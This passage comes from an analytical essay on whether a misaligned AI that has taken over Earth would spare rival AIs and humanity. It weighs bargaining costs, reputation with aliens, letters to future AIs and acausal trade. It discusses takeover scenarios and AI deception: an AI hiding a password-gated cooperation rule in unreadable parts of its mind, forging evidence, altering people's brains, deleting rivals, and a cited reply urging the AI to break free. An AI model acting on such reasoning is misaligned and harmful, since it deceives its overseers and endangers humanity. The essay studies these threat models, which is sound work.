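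Some of the tools for bargaining with aliens may not carry over to Earth either. A deal at a border has to bind territories hundreds of millions of light-years across, and neither side can inspect most of what the other owns. On Earth, the AI may be able to seize the rival's computers and read everything on them. Both kinds of deal would use the same theory of bargaining, and perhaps a mind that the other side can read, but they would need different ways to check that the other side complies.

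### An illustration with invented numbers

The cost of bargaining has three parts. *F* is the fixed cost of developing the machinery, *s* is the share that the AI concedes to the rival, and *b* is the risk that remains after the deal, such as the chance that the rival breaks it and wins. Eliminating the rival has a cost and a risk of its own, which together come to *E*. All of these are fractions of everything the AI could otherwise get, and the AI has linear returns. It bargains if *F* + *s* + *b* is less than *E*. If it needs the machinery for aliens anyway, *F* drops out and it bargains if *s* + *b* is less than *E*. (The extra cost of using the machinery on Earth is set at zero, which favors bargaining.)

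The table measures everything in billionths and sets *F* at 1.

| Situation | Share *s* | Remaining risk *b* | Bargaining, with *F* | Bargaining, without *F* | Elimination *E* | Does dropping *F* change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival gets a hundredth of everything | 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 10,000,001.1 | 10,000,000.1 | 0.5 | No, it eliminates |
| Rival gets a trillionth | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.101 | 0.101 | 0.5 | Yes, it now bargains |
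| Rival gets a trillionth, and elimination is almost free | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.101 | 0.101 | 0.01 | No, it eliminates |
| Rival gets a trillionth but might break the deal | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,001.001 | 1,000.001 | 0.5 | No, it eliminates |
| Rival gets a trillionth, and elimination is costly | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.101 | 0.101 | 5 | No, it bargains anyway |

Dropping *F* changes the choice only if the loss from elimination is between *s* + *b* and *F* + *s* + *b*, so the two policies must already be within *F* of each other. When *F* is a billionth, that would be quite a coincidence unless the losses from both policies are close to zero.

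It isn't clear why a rival that the AI could delete so easily would get a hundredth of everything. A rival that could bargain for that share would more likely have about a 1 percent chance of winning a fight. The AI would then expect to lose about as much from the risk of defeat as from giving up the share, so its choice depends on whether *F* + *b* is smaller than the damage the fight would do. If the fight would destroy a millionth of everything, and the rival would almost certainly keep its word, the AI should make the deal even if it has to supply all the resources for the machinery. A dangerous rival can therefore get a deal whether or not aliens exist.

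Sharing the overhead of bargaining matters most when a rival is weak and wants very little. An AI with steeply diminishing returns to resources might be content with a single star system, which is far less than a billionth of the reachable universe. An AI that wants as many thumbtacks as possible would always have a use for more resources, though it would take any offer that beat its chances in a fight.

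### Why a local rival is a different problem

Alien AIs may be hundreds of millions of years away, while a rival on Earth could be dangerous this week. The AI could delete the rival now and develop the machinery for bargaining with aliens later. If it hasn't started that work yet, it would have to develop the machinery early to use it on the rival, when it is busy securing its hold on Earth and any delay could be dangerous. The first space probes might need to carry a policy for dealing with aliens, but they would probably launch only after the AI had dealt with its rivals on Earth, and it could send them improvements by radio.

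The AI could also switch the rival off and store it until the machinery was ready. That solves the timing problem but destroys the rival's bargaining power, because an AI that can store its rival using almost no resources has no need to offer the rival anything.

Mind inspection might even make it more attractive to eliminate a rival, because it may reveal where the rival has hidden its copies, what it fears and how to defeat it. Two equals can open their minds a little at a time, and either can stop if the other doesn't do the same, but a weak rival may have to reveal everything first. In the illustration, the machinery that removes *F* from the cost of bargaining would then also lower *E*.

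The AI has to deal with whatever AIs alien civilizations produce, but it can stop humans from building new rivals. If it instead became known for giving every new rival a share, people would have a reason to build more.

### Humans and the machinery

Humans might accept a very small share, so the fixed effort of bargaining could matter in their case. But they can't use most of the tools for it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that people would be unlikely to design a trustworthy joint successor, or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. People could not check the AI's mind, and the AI would find a human brain harder to read than a file.

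The AI could, however, deal with people in simpler ways. If humans agreed to build no rival in exchange for being allowed to live on, the AI could check that they complied by watching their laboratories and power supplies, without reading anyone's mind. Humans would have to trust the AI to keep its side of the bargain. The AI could still make the deal, but people would have no protection if it later changed its mind.

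Good bargaining between AIs could also leave humans worse off. Hanson has argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs that can merge their goals don't need such laws. Colonial history is a rough parallel. European powers often fought each other but divided most of Africa among themselves fairly peacefully, which did nothing for the people who lived there.

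### When taking is worse than dealing

Even without aliens or special mechanisms, a strong party can sometimes gain more from a deal than from theft. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that doesn't care about people but wants their zinc to make paperclips. The AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it if people can punish theft and are better off punishing it than tolerating it.

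If they can't punish it, the AI can still choose between taking everything at once and taking a moderate amount every year. Suppose that taking everything yields 10 units in the first year but only 2 in each later year, because people have fled or no longer bother to produce much. Moderate taking yields 6 units every year. If the AI values each year's zinc at δ times the zinc of the year before, moderate taking is better when

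6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 0.5. An AI that is patient enough therefore leaves people with enough to keep them working.

In Thompson's model, this can happen when people can flee to a rival AI that takes less. It can also happen when one AI rules everyone, because it then loses whatever its subjects stop producing. Thompson compares this AI to a rational autocrat who taxes people rather than ruining them. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more.

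Humans have some leverage even if the AI has only one chance to take from them. They can make just enough zinc for their own needs and promise more if the AI compensates them in advance. The AI accepts if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as leaving people alone. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't flee, and the AI is impatient.

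An AI that controls Earth meets two of these conditions. Nobody can punish it, and alien AIs are much too far away for people to flee to them. But if it cares about meetings hundreds of millions of years from now, it must be extremely patient. By Thompson's reasoning, such an AI would keep humanity alive and tax it.

That reasoning works only if the AI wants what people produce. Thompson expects it would, because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI made zinc better than people do, its time would be worth more on harder tasks, so it would leave the zinc to them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* objects that comparative advantage doesn't ensure the weaker party earns enough to live on, and cites the decline in horse numbers.

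The AI could also replace people with machines that use the same land and energy. Suppose taxing people yields 6 units a year, while machines would yield 7, but making the switch uses up 50 units. An AI that looks ten years ahead would keep the people, because the machines would yield only 10 extra units in that time. An AI that looks a million years ahead would replace them. Patience protects people in Thompson's model because they are the best source of zinc, but if they weren't, it would give the AI a stronger reason to get rid of them.

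The model also leaves out the danger of people building a second AI, which would make it riskier for the first AI to keep them alive. A captive rival AI could produce far more than people could, and might be worth taxing for a while. But the first AI could get the same work from copies of itself, which would be much less likely to turn on it.

While several AIs compete on Earth, people may be able to flee from one to another. Thompson notes that they lose this option if the AIs collude. They would also lose it if the AIs made a value handshake, because only one AI would remain.

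## Would aliens learn how the AI treated its rivals, and would they care?

An AI with nothing to gain from its rivals on Earth might still spare them to build a good reputation with aliens, who could use its past conduct to predict its future conduct. A shopkeeper who could safely cheat a passing tourist may charge him the normal price because the neighbors are watching. Similarly, an AI that could safely kill everyone on Earth might hold back because aliens may one day want to know what happened to its makers.

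### What a reputation needs

A reputation restrains the shopkeeper only if his neighbors can find out what he did, if what he did is evidence of how he will treat them, and if they treat him better or worse because of it.

Any of these can fail. If the tourist leaves without telling anyone, the neighbors learn nothing. If the shopkeeper cheats only people who can't read the price tags, neighbors who can read them have little to fear. If he owns the only shop in town, they will keep buying from him whatever they think of him.

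An AI on Earth could be in any of these positions. It might delete a rival inside a sealed data center and leave no trace. It might betray weak parties but still deal honestly with strong ones. An alien AI that knew everything it had done might still trade with it because the trade was worthwhile.

The AI also has to foresee how aliens will react, since it deals with its rivals long before it meets any aliens. If it doesn't expect them to punish it for killing humanity, their willingness to do so won't deter it.

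### Sparing one's makers

The most developed version of the argument is about keeping humans alive, a policy its supporters call "preserving progenitors". An AI from Earth doesn't know whether aliens exist, where they are or how they think. Some alien AIs may share the goals of the species that built them and object to a newcomer that killed its own makers. Others may not care about humans but may see their extinction as a sign that the AI takes whatever it can. Either kind might attack the AI or exclude it from alliances and agreements to share resources. Keeping humans alive would reduce that risk and use few of the AI's resources.

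Living people would also be external evidence that the AI had lived beside a much weaker party for a very long time without destroying it. The AI could point to them without revealing how it thinks or what weapons it has.

Aliens may not care enough to refuse to deal with the AI, though. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling and won in March 2014, yet the two countries signed a trade agreement that July. Alien AIs might similarly deplore what happened to humanity and still negotiate a border with the AI responsible.

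In an online discussion, a defender of the idea compared space to a prison, where inmates sometimes attack a newcomer because of whom he hurt outside. A skeptic replied that aliens would not automatically side with the AI's makers, because people's sympathies in a story about a created species overthrowing its creators depend mostly on which side was cruel. The skeptic added that people feel no loyalty to evolution, even though it produced them.

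### Letters to future AIs

Several writers have put the case to the AI in letters they hope it will read. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) describes some early ones. In 2007 J. Storrs Hall opened a book on machine ethics with a letter urging future AIs to keep the consciences people had given them, because these would help them cooperate with other AIs. The same year, Rolf Nelson promised that if people built a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity in the simulation.

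Turchin's letter gives an unfriendly AI about 40 reasons to let people live. One is based on a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and would take him to town for a fee, but the man can only pay once they arrive. By then he has no reason to pay, and a driver who foresees this leaves him there. People who build an AI are like the driver, since they hope it will treat them kindly in return once it no longer needs them.

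The man has a reason to pay if he expects to need other drivers and they will hear how he behaved. Turchin suggests that the AI is in the same position because aliens may exist. In the arrangement he proposes, distant observers take the AI's treatment of humanity as evidence of how far they can trust it.

Turchin also estimates how much material the AI would need to comply. At 10 tons per person, a space station for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons, less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the inner solar system. But this estimate assumes the AI moves everyone into the station. Leaving Earth alone would mean giving up far more material, and the estimate doesn't include any delay to the AI's expansion. He puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1 percent.

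In a 2023 letter, James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller argue that treating humans well may signal trustworthiness, especially to biological aliens, and that people could serve as ambassadors to them. They also appeal to property rights, since other powerful agents may worry about their own possessions if the AI kills people and takes what they own.

In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and made its claims about aliens more cautious. He warns the AI that it cannot know how aliens would interpret the killing of humanity or large engineering works on planets and stars. If aliens disliked seeing stars enclosed in collectors, the AI would have to give up most of its plans to earn a good reputation with them, and sparing Earth would make little difference.

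A published reply to the 2023 letter disagrees and advises the AI to break free. It argues that most aliens will also be AIs, and that an AI that meets hostile biological aliens can ally with other machines that escaped their makers. On this view, an alien AI that still serves its makers is a reason to prepare for war, but not to look after billions of people. The reply says the AI should keep a few thousand humans at most, much as people could conserve sloths without supporting a billion of them. The AI could house these humans in a space habitat and cut off the air if they caused trouble.

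The reply is harsh, but its point about numbers is hard to answer. If aliens only check whether the AI's makers still exist, the AI can satisfy them by keeping a few thousand prisoners. The AI's concern for its reputation protects most people only if aliens also ask how many it spared and how they live.

### Could aliens find out?

Suppose the nearest alien AI is 500 million light-years away. It would need a telescope nearly 20,000 kilometers wide, wider than Earth, just to see Earth as a separate dot beside the sun, and one many times wider than Neptune's orbit to make out a city. The light would also take 500 million years to reach it, and probes from Earth's AI might arrive soon after.

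Most of what distant aliens learned about Earth would therefore come from the AI, which would have had hundreds of millions of years to prepare its account. The AI could invent historical records. It could kill everyone, store some DNA and grow new people shortly before the meeting. If aliens wanted to interview survivors, it could alter people's brains so that they smiled and praised it. Miller and his coauthors suggest that aliens might use the radio signals people have been sending into space for decades to tell survivors from replacements. But the AI would have recordings of those broadcasts and could make its replacements match them.

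Forged evidence could undermine the AI's incentive to preserve people. If killing them and faking the evidence takes fewer resources than preserving them, an indifferent AI will do that. Aliens that expect this won't ask for evidence, and then the AI has no reason to fake it or to spare anyone. The essay on preserving progenitors concedes that this is one of its weaker points, but answers that an AI that really had preserved its makers would want to prove it, and might invite observers or build durable records.

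Distant aliens couldn't arrive in time to see how the AI dealt with people, but quiet aliens already in the solar system could be watching. Their probes might observe everything from places the AI didn't know about, so it couldn't be sure of deceiving them. The AI would therefore have more reason to worry about its reputation with nearby aliens than with the distant civilizations that the grabby model predicts, but there is no direct evidence that any aliens are nearby.

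Aliens would have even less evidence of how the AI treated other AIs. If the AI deletes a rival, nothing visible changes on Earth. If it stores the rival as a file and shows the file to aliens, they can't easily tell whether the rival ever existed or the AI made up the file to show them. If humans never managed to build the rival, the AI has nothing to show.

### What a cheap sign proves

Even genuine survivors might be weak evidence that an AI is trustworthy. Suppose aliens think half of all AIs are trustworthy and 90 percent of the trustworthy ones spare their makers. The table shows how much aliens should trust an AI once they know whether it spared its makers, depending on how many untrustworthy AIs also spare theirs.

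| Untrustworthy AIs that spare their makers | Trust in an AI that spared them | Trust in an AI that killed them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

Even treacherous AIs will spare people if they give up very little by doing so, as in the first row. An AI that spares its makers then gains only three points of trust, but one that kills them loses 17. So an AI may have reason to keep people alive even if it gets almost no credit for doing so.

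A more generous AI might give humanity whole galaxies to make the sign more convincing. But a sacrifice generally separates honest agents from dishonest ones only if the dishonest ones lose more by making it or gain less from it. A treacherous AI would lose as much as an honest one by giving up galaxies, and it may gain more from being trusted. Sparing people would be hardest for an AI in a hurry, so doing it is better evidence of patience than of honesty. Evidence of patience is still useful to aliens, because a patient AI has more to lose from breaking a long-lasting agreement.

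### Would reading minds make the record redundant?

If alien AIs can inspect the AI's mind, they may not need to know its history. The AI could inspect them too, and if it found that they did not care about anyone's makers, it would lose a reason to preserve its own makers.

Supporters of preserving progenitors reply that opening its mind to a stranger would be dangerous for the AI, because doing so could reveal its abilities, goals and weak points. The AI would not know whether the alien was more advanced, or whether the honest mind the alien displayed was fake. Both sides might refuse to open their minds and look instead for evidence that doesn't expose them.

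This reply is strongest if the AI meets a much older neighbor early on. Equals who meet at a distant border have less to fear, because they can reveal themselves gradually. The AI's treatment of its rivals is also harder to check than its thoughts. An alien that can't work out what a machine in front of it is thinking can hardly verify the welfare of a species hundreds of millions of light-years away.

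An AI that let aliens inspect its mind might show them how it had treated its makers. But if the inspection also showed that it would keep its agreements, its past would matter only to aliens that wanted to reward or punish past conduct for its own sake. The AI can't know in advance whether it will meet such aliens, so it has a reason to keep people alive if doing so takes very few resources.

### Betraying only those who can't tell

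Soares has an objection that would hold even if aliens knew exactly what had happened on Earth. He was arguing against the hope that an AI's way of making decisions would lead it to share the universe with humanity. To show why it wouldn't, he imagines the AI playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. With the points used earlier, the AI gets 3 if it cooperates and 5 if it defects. The rock can't respond to what the AI does, so the AI defects.

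Soares calls anyone in the rock's position a "cooperate-rock", and he thinks this describes people who release an AI without understanding it. They might look over its code, guess that there is an even chance it will give them half the universe, and release it because a quarter of the universe on average sounds good. But they would also release many AIs that intend to keep everything, because those would look the same to them. Since their decision doesn't depend on whether this particular AI will share, the AI gains nothing by sharing.

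Soares describes how an AI might cheat people and still make deals with aliens. In a corner of its mind that people can't make sense of, the AI hides a password and a rule to cooperate only with those who understand the mind well enough to find the password. People inspect the mind, miss the hidden parts and decide that it looks trustworthy enough. An alien superintelligence reads all of it, finds the password ("potato" in Soares's example) and gets honest treatment.

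The alien would then learn very little from humanity's fate. It would learn that the AI betrays parties that can't detect betrayal, but it would know that it can detect betrayal itself.

Aliens might refuse to deal with such an AI on principle, and Soares grants that if enough of them did, it could change the AI's policy. Suppose 10 percent of the parties the AI will face are rocks, and the other 90 percent cooperate only with those who cooperate with both them and rocks. An AI that cooperates with everyone, including rocks, gets 3 points each time. One that exploits rocks gets 5 points from them but only 1 from everyone else, for a lower average of 1.4.

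With these payoffs, exploiting a rock gains 2 points and being punished for it loses 2, so to deter the AI, the punishers must have more to offer than the rocks do. Soares doubts that they would. If humans could have had half of the reachable universe, aliens that object on principle would have to offer the AI gains worth more than that. He also doubts that there are many such aliens. He is less sure how far the AI would go to hide parts of its mind, since the extra complexity might scare off trading partners that could barely understand it. But he would be surprised if superintelligences refused to deal because of that complexity.

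Soares's numbers matter less if people ask for less. Letting humanity live might take a billionth of the AI's resources or less, so punishers could deter it from killing people with far less than half a universe. Soares considers an even smaller request, for a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. He still expects the AI to refuse, because it could become almost perfectly certain that people had not understood its mind. That is a good reason for the AI not to honor a bargain with people, but it doesn't affect whether some aliens would punish the AI for killing them. Only a few aliens would have to, because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources.

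### Which record would an alien want to see?

So far "restraint" has covered several kinds of conduct that different aliens might care about for different reasons.

| Whom the AI treated well | What could show it | Which aliens might care |
|---|---|---|
| An equal | A deal it kept with a rival AI that could have fought back | Alien AIs about as strong as it is |
| Someone weaker | A defeated AI or a human population that it left alone | Smaller civilizations, and any that might fall behind |
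| Its makers | People living well | Aliens that still have makers, or that serve them |

An equally strong alien AI mainly needs to know whether the misaligned AI keeps agreements with those who can check on it and retaliate. The AI's treatment of humans can't show this, because humans can do neither. Its treatment of a rival AI from Earth could, if the two had once been evenly matched and had kept a treaty for millions of years. But a rival that strong could probably get a deal even if the AI didn't care about its reputation. A rival that the AI could delete at any moment most needs the AI to care, but sparing that rival would give the alien AI the least evidence of how the AI treats equals.

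How the AI treated weaker rivals would matter more to aliens weaker than itself. In the grabby aliens model, neighboring civilizations may differ greatly in size, and the smaller one would want to know how the larger one treats parties it could crush. Equals might also care, because an agreement between them may have to last for billions of years, and one side might fall behind in that time. A record of treating weaker rivals badly would therefore worry both weaker aliens and equals, though some aliens might see mercy as weakness.

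How the AI treated its makers would matter to a narrower audience, namely an alien species that controls its own AI or an alien AI that values its makers. Miller and his coauthors suggest it could also matter to the AIs that the first AI builds. The first AI can't closely control agents in distant galaxies, and their goals may drift. Miller and his coauthors hope that an AI that spared its makers would help establish a custom of doing so, and would have less to fear from its own creations. But an AI able to design its successors could build them to be loyal instead of setting an example.

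Humans are weaker than the AI and they also made it, so by sparing them it builds a record of how it treats the weak and a record of how it treats its makers. Sparing a defeated rival AI builds only the first record and is more dangerous. A rival that humans have not yet built cannot be mistreated, so preventing its creation would hurt the AI's reputation only if aliens objected to how it treated the people who wanted to build one.

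### How likely must a reward be?

Since none of the probabilities is known, it helps to ask how large they would have to be. Let *p* be the chance that the AI ever meets aliens. Let *r* be the net chance that they learn of its restraint and reward it, after subtracting the chance that they hold it against the AI. Let *V* be the share of its resources at stake in how they treat it, and *c* the cost of restraint as a share of the same resources. For an AI with linear returns that does not discount the future, restraint pays if

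*p* × *r* × *V* > *c*.

The table uses invented numbers for illustration. It assumes that a tenth of everything is at stake and, in the last column, that the AI has a 10 percent chance of meeting aliens.

| Cost of restraint *c* | Combined chance needed, *p* × *r* | Net chance of reward needed, *r*, if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | More than 10⁻⁸ | More than one in 10 million |
| 10⁻³ | More than 10⁻² | More than one in 10 |

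Once the AI has secured its position, feeding and guarding people might take a billionth of everything it has. Sparing a rival that added a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything to it would mean an expected loss of a thousandth. To justify the smaller loss, *r* would need to be only one in 10 million. If aliens had a 1 percent chance of learning the truth, a 1 percent chance of finding it relevant once they did, and a 1 percent chance of then acting on it, *r* would be one in a million. That would justify sparing well-guarded people, but it is 100,000 times too small to justify sparing a dangerous rival.

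The comparison also has to include the option of faking evidence of restraint. If faked evidence would win the same reward 99 times out of 100, real restraint would give the AI an advantage only in the remaining case. In the example, *r* would fall from one in a million to one in 100 million, and even using a billionth of its resources to guard people would no longer be worthwhile for the AI.

Because mercy would require so little sacrifice, it matters a great deal whether *r* is above zero. An AI that thinks aliens are as likely to despise mercy as to admire it should set *r* at zero, and then even a small sacrifice wouldn't be worthwhile. Turchin argues that the two possibilities don't cancel, because sparing people is easier to reverse than killing them. That argument is weaker for a rival AI, since the AI might not get another chance to stop a rival that had escaped. A superintelligence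 may also soon work out what aliens are likely to want, and it would then act on its best estimate.

### Asking aliens in advance

People might try to raise *r* by asking aliens to reward AIs for good behavior. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (Miller and avturchin, 2025) proposes broadcasting a message while people still control the transmitters. (Miller is the James Miller of the 2023 letter, and avturchin is Turchin's username.) The message would say that Earth may soon produce a dangerous superintelligence, and that nobody should run code or build machines from instructions sent from here. An AI could use such instructions to take over a distant civilization without sending a ship, which Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* calls a "SETI-attack", after the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

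In the message, people would also ask aliens to treat an AI more favorably if it had treated its creators well, and would promise to do the same for AIs the aliens built. An earlier proposal, *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, relies on punishment instead. Civilizations would commit to being hostile toward misaligned AIs, so that an AI expecting to meet them would rather change its goals than risk destruction.

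Miller and avturchin would send the warning with existing equipment, such as the antennas that communicate with space probes. They suggest aiming at sunlike stars in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, because aliens on nearby stars are probably watching already. If a hostile AI then set out for Andromeda at 90 percent of the speed of light, it would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning.

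Commenters on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* asked how much energy sending a warning would take, and whether a receiver would have to be the size of a solar system. The replies assumed that advanced aliens would have very large receivers, but gave no calculation. A rough calculation suggests that distance alone doesn't rule the idea out. Before it collapsed in 2020, the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico had a radar that was as bright along its beam as a source sending 20 trillion watts in all directions. A dish in Andromeda a few hundred kilometers wide could receive such a beam at around one bit per second, so a 10,000-bit message would take about three hours. For aliens 500 million light-years away, the dish would have to be 200 times as wide. Either dish would have to be pointing at Earth and tuned to the right frequency during the few hours the message was arriving.

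It is harder to say who would benefit from hearing the message. A civilization may spend only a couple of centuries able to receive radio signals before it faces superintelligence. Older civilizations have either survived their own AIs or been replaced by them, so they hardly need a warning from people. Miller and avturchin answer that the request to reward good behavior is still useful, since a civilization of any age could grant it. But aliens that want to protect young species from their AIs can already guess that people want to live, and a request gives other aliens little reason to start protecting them.

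The promise in return is also weak. People could reward anyone else's AI only if they stayed in control of their own, in which case they wouldn't need the aliens' help.

The broadcast might affect the AI on Earth even if no alien ever received it. At a minimum, Miller and avturchin expect the message to end up in the AI's training data, which might lead it to take biological aliens more seriously. They also point out that the AI would have to wait 5 million years for a reply from Andromeda before it could conclude anything from not getting one. If it had people under guard, it could keep them alive that long using few resources. It would have less reason to be as patient with a rival AI, which could use the time to escape.

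## Can an AI be bound by agreements with aliens it has not met?

In an acausal agreement, each side works out what the other would agree to and keeps its own part of the bargain, though the two never communicate. Reputation can restrain the AI only if aliens eventually find out what it did on Earth, but an acausal agreement doesn't require them to find out anything.

In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander explains how two parties might make a deal without communicating. In his example, two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms, each with a perfect model of the other's brain. One player thinks of a deal in which both cooperate. The other sees the offer in his model of her and decides whether to accept, and she sees his decision in her model of him. Neither has to trust the other, because each can see what the other will do.

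An AI on Earth would not have a perfect model of an alien AI, so it would have to guess what most superintelligences are like and what they would agree to. The agreement would help the AI's rivals on Earth only if it covered them.

### The new AI and its older brother

Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* begins with an AI waking up near the center of a galaxy more than two billion years ago. Within milliseconds it works out that the universe is far too old for it to be the first superintelligence. Any AI even a few days older would be too powerful to resist and would probably destroy it as a competitor.

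The new AI can't win a war, but in a few thousand years it could build weapons that would ruin whole regions of space for an attacker. It plans to use them to negotiate the terms of its surrender. It sees no reason to wait, so it builds a model of the older AI it fears in a sealed part of its own mind and starts talking to that model.

The model, Older Brother, also fears older superintelligences. Only one superintelligence can be the oldest, and even that one would have thought at first that it probably wasn't, and spent its first milliseconds planning its surrender. The two therefore settle on a compromise rule for every AI that reasons as they do. When two AIs meet, the stronger one protects the weaker one's goals as long as that isn't too inconvenient, either by merging their goals or by leaving the weaker one alone in its own star system.

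Older Brother also asks the new AI to spare every civilization that might one day produce a superintelligence, because Older Brother can't pursue its goals if nobody ever builds it. The new AI must also send these civilizations no signals and hide its large engineering works from them, since even a few vanishing stars could change what they value and so what they build. The new AI agrees. The story playfully suggests that people see no aliens because older AIs have been hiding from us to let us build our own.

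On Earth, the compromise rule would apply to an existing rival AI, and the sparing rule to humans and any rival they might still build.

### What the compromise is worth

Older Brother argues for compromise with an example of two stars a thousand light-years apart, whose civilizations are at about the same stage. An AI is created at one of them. It may be the first, or the other star may have produced one within the last thousand years, too recently for the news to have arrived.

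Suppose the AI and an alien superintelligence are equally likely to be the stronger. Without an agreement, the stronger takes everything, which is worth 1, and the weaker gets nothing, so each expects 0.5. Now suppose each promises to leave the other a tenth if it is the stronger. With linear returns, each expects 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so neither gains from the promise. A commenter on the story pointed out that a paperclip maximizer with linear returns would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half.

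If value grows with the square root of resources, nine tenths of everything is worth about 0.95 and one tenth about 0.32. The average is 0.63, so both AIs gain from the promise.

Merging goals can help even AIs with linear returns, as it did the paperclip and thumbtack AIs. If the merged AI achieves 0.7 of what each could have achieved with all the resources, each gets a certain 0.7 instead of an expected 0.5.

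All of this assumes an even chance of being the stronger. The table shows what happens as the AI becomes more confident.

| Chance of being the stronger | No agreement | A tenth for the weaker, linear returns | A tenth for the weaker, square-root returns | Merged goal worth 0.7 to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
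| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

An AI that is confident of being the stronger side could still offer less. With square-root returns and a 90 percent chance of being stronger, it does best if both sides promise about 1 percent. If that chance is 99 percent, the best promise is about 0.01 percent, and if the AI is certain, the best promise is zero.

Two other commenters argued that an AI created early in the universe's history has good reason to think it is the oldest, so it has little reason to promise anything. If AIs can estimate their relative ages precisely and don't mind taking risks, the older one should end up with all the gains from an agreement.

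The compromise rule fares better under the grabby aliens model, because starting earlier need not give an AI better technology by the time it meets another. An AI that has just taken over Earth could remain unsure for a very long time whether its future neighbors will be larger or smaller than itself.

### A rival the AI already knows is weaker

The AI has no such doubt about a rival in a data center on Earth. Its situation there matches the bottom row of the table, where every agreement is worse for it than none. If it weighs its options in light of what it now knows, it can accept the compromise rule for aliens and still delete the rival.

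The AI might instead keep the policy it would have chosen before it knew who was stronger. Decision theorists test this idea with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In Alexander's version, God tosses a coin. On tails, he gives you $1 million, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the $5.

After the toss, paying gains the agent nothing and loses it $5. But before the toss, an agent that would pay could expect $499,997.50 (half of $1 million minus half of $5), while one that would refuse could expect nothing. So an agent that updates on the result keeps its $5, while one that sticks to the best policy from before the toss pays.

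*The Hour I First Believed* applies the same reasoning to a rich person and a poor person. The poor one says that he would have given charity if their positions had been reversed, provided he expected the rich one to do the same, and asks for charity now. Alexander suggests that superintelligences might for this reason give weaker ones more weight in an agreement than their strength would earn them. He admits that the argument passes over some difficulties, including whether the poor person can really predict what the rich one would have done. (He published the essay on April Fools' Day, and it ends by deriving something very like God.)

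An existing rival AI on Earth may fit this argument better than any alien. Suppose two companies train similar AIs by similar methods, and each AI has about an even chance of winning. Because the AIs are so alike, each can predict the other fairly well. They are in much the same position as the AIs at the two stars, so a promise to treat the loser well could be worth making. If the winner still follows the policy it would have chosen before the race, it keeps the promise. The argument doesn't cover a rival that starts years later in a much weaker laboratory, because the first AI was never in doubt about which of them would win.

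*Acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2017) argues that timing is the main problem. An agent that thinks about counterfactual mugging in advance has a reason to become one that would pay. But if it first hears of the problem after the coin has landed, it has been lucky, and paying would only undo its luck. Armstrong replaces the coin with the question of whether 17 × 19 is 323. The agent may not know at first, but it should work out the answer before it promises anything. An AI on Earth can usually find out just as easily whether it is stronger than its rivals.

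The AI would therefore have to make the promise early, while it was still one of several and people still controlled its training. At that stage, it might not be able to bind its later self, or might not have thought about the matter.

The winner could keep its promise and still destroy the rival, because the compromise rule protects the weaker AI's goals, not the AI itself. If the rival wants thumbtacks, the winner can delete it and make some thumbtacks, and the rival would have no reason to object. A promise to humans would be harder to keep if they were dead, because survival is a large part of what they want. But humans are poorly placed to make such an agreement because, like Soares's rock, they can't tell which AIs would keep it.

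### A threat from an AI that may never exist

The sparing rule has a weaker foundation. When Older Brother first asks for it, the new AI replies that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage." If the new AI wipes out the civilization that would have built Older Brother, Older Brother will never exist and so can't object.

Older Brother threatens that if it comes into existence, it will destroy any AI that would have wiped out its makers. The new AI objects that Older Brother would gain nothing from this by then, since its makers would already have built it. Older Brother compares itself to the man in Parfit's hitchhiker, who pays his driver after reaching town because the driver only takes people who will pay. It will act as if its choice could still determine whether anyone builds it.

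The new AI gives in, but its objection was largely right. A rival that humans never build can't punish anyone. Only alien AIs that already exist could carry out the threat, and they would be punishing an AI on Earth for a policy that might have prevented them from existing but didn't. A commenter on the story doubted that they would bother. An AI that had conquered many young civilizations might have more resources than an AI that tried to punish it, which would then risk destruction for the sake of AIs that don't exist.

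The commenter thought an AI would do better to make peace with every AI it met and conquer every civilization that had not built one yet. They compared this to collusion, in which established companies share a market and keep newcomers out. An AI on Earth that followed this strategy would bargain with aliens, and perhaps with a rival too strong to delete, but would make sure people never built another AI.

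Armstrong comes to a similar conclusion by a different route. If someone told you there was an even chance that you would have been born with completely different and stupid values, you would have no reason to start serving those values now. A deal between your two possible selves might have been worthwhile before either existed, but you can only agree to it once you exist, when you have nothing left to gain from it. Armstrong calls such a deal insurance against never existing. He allows that it could be worthwhile if the worlds in which you were never born also existed and you cared about what happened in them, or if many existing agents had committed themselves to such deals and to enforcing them.

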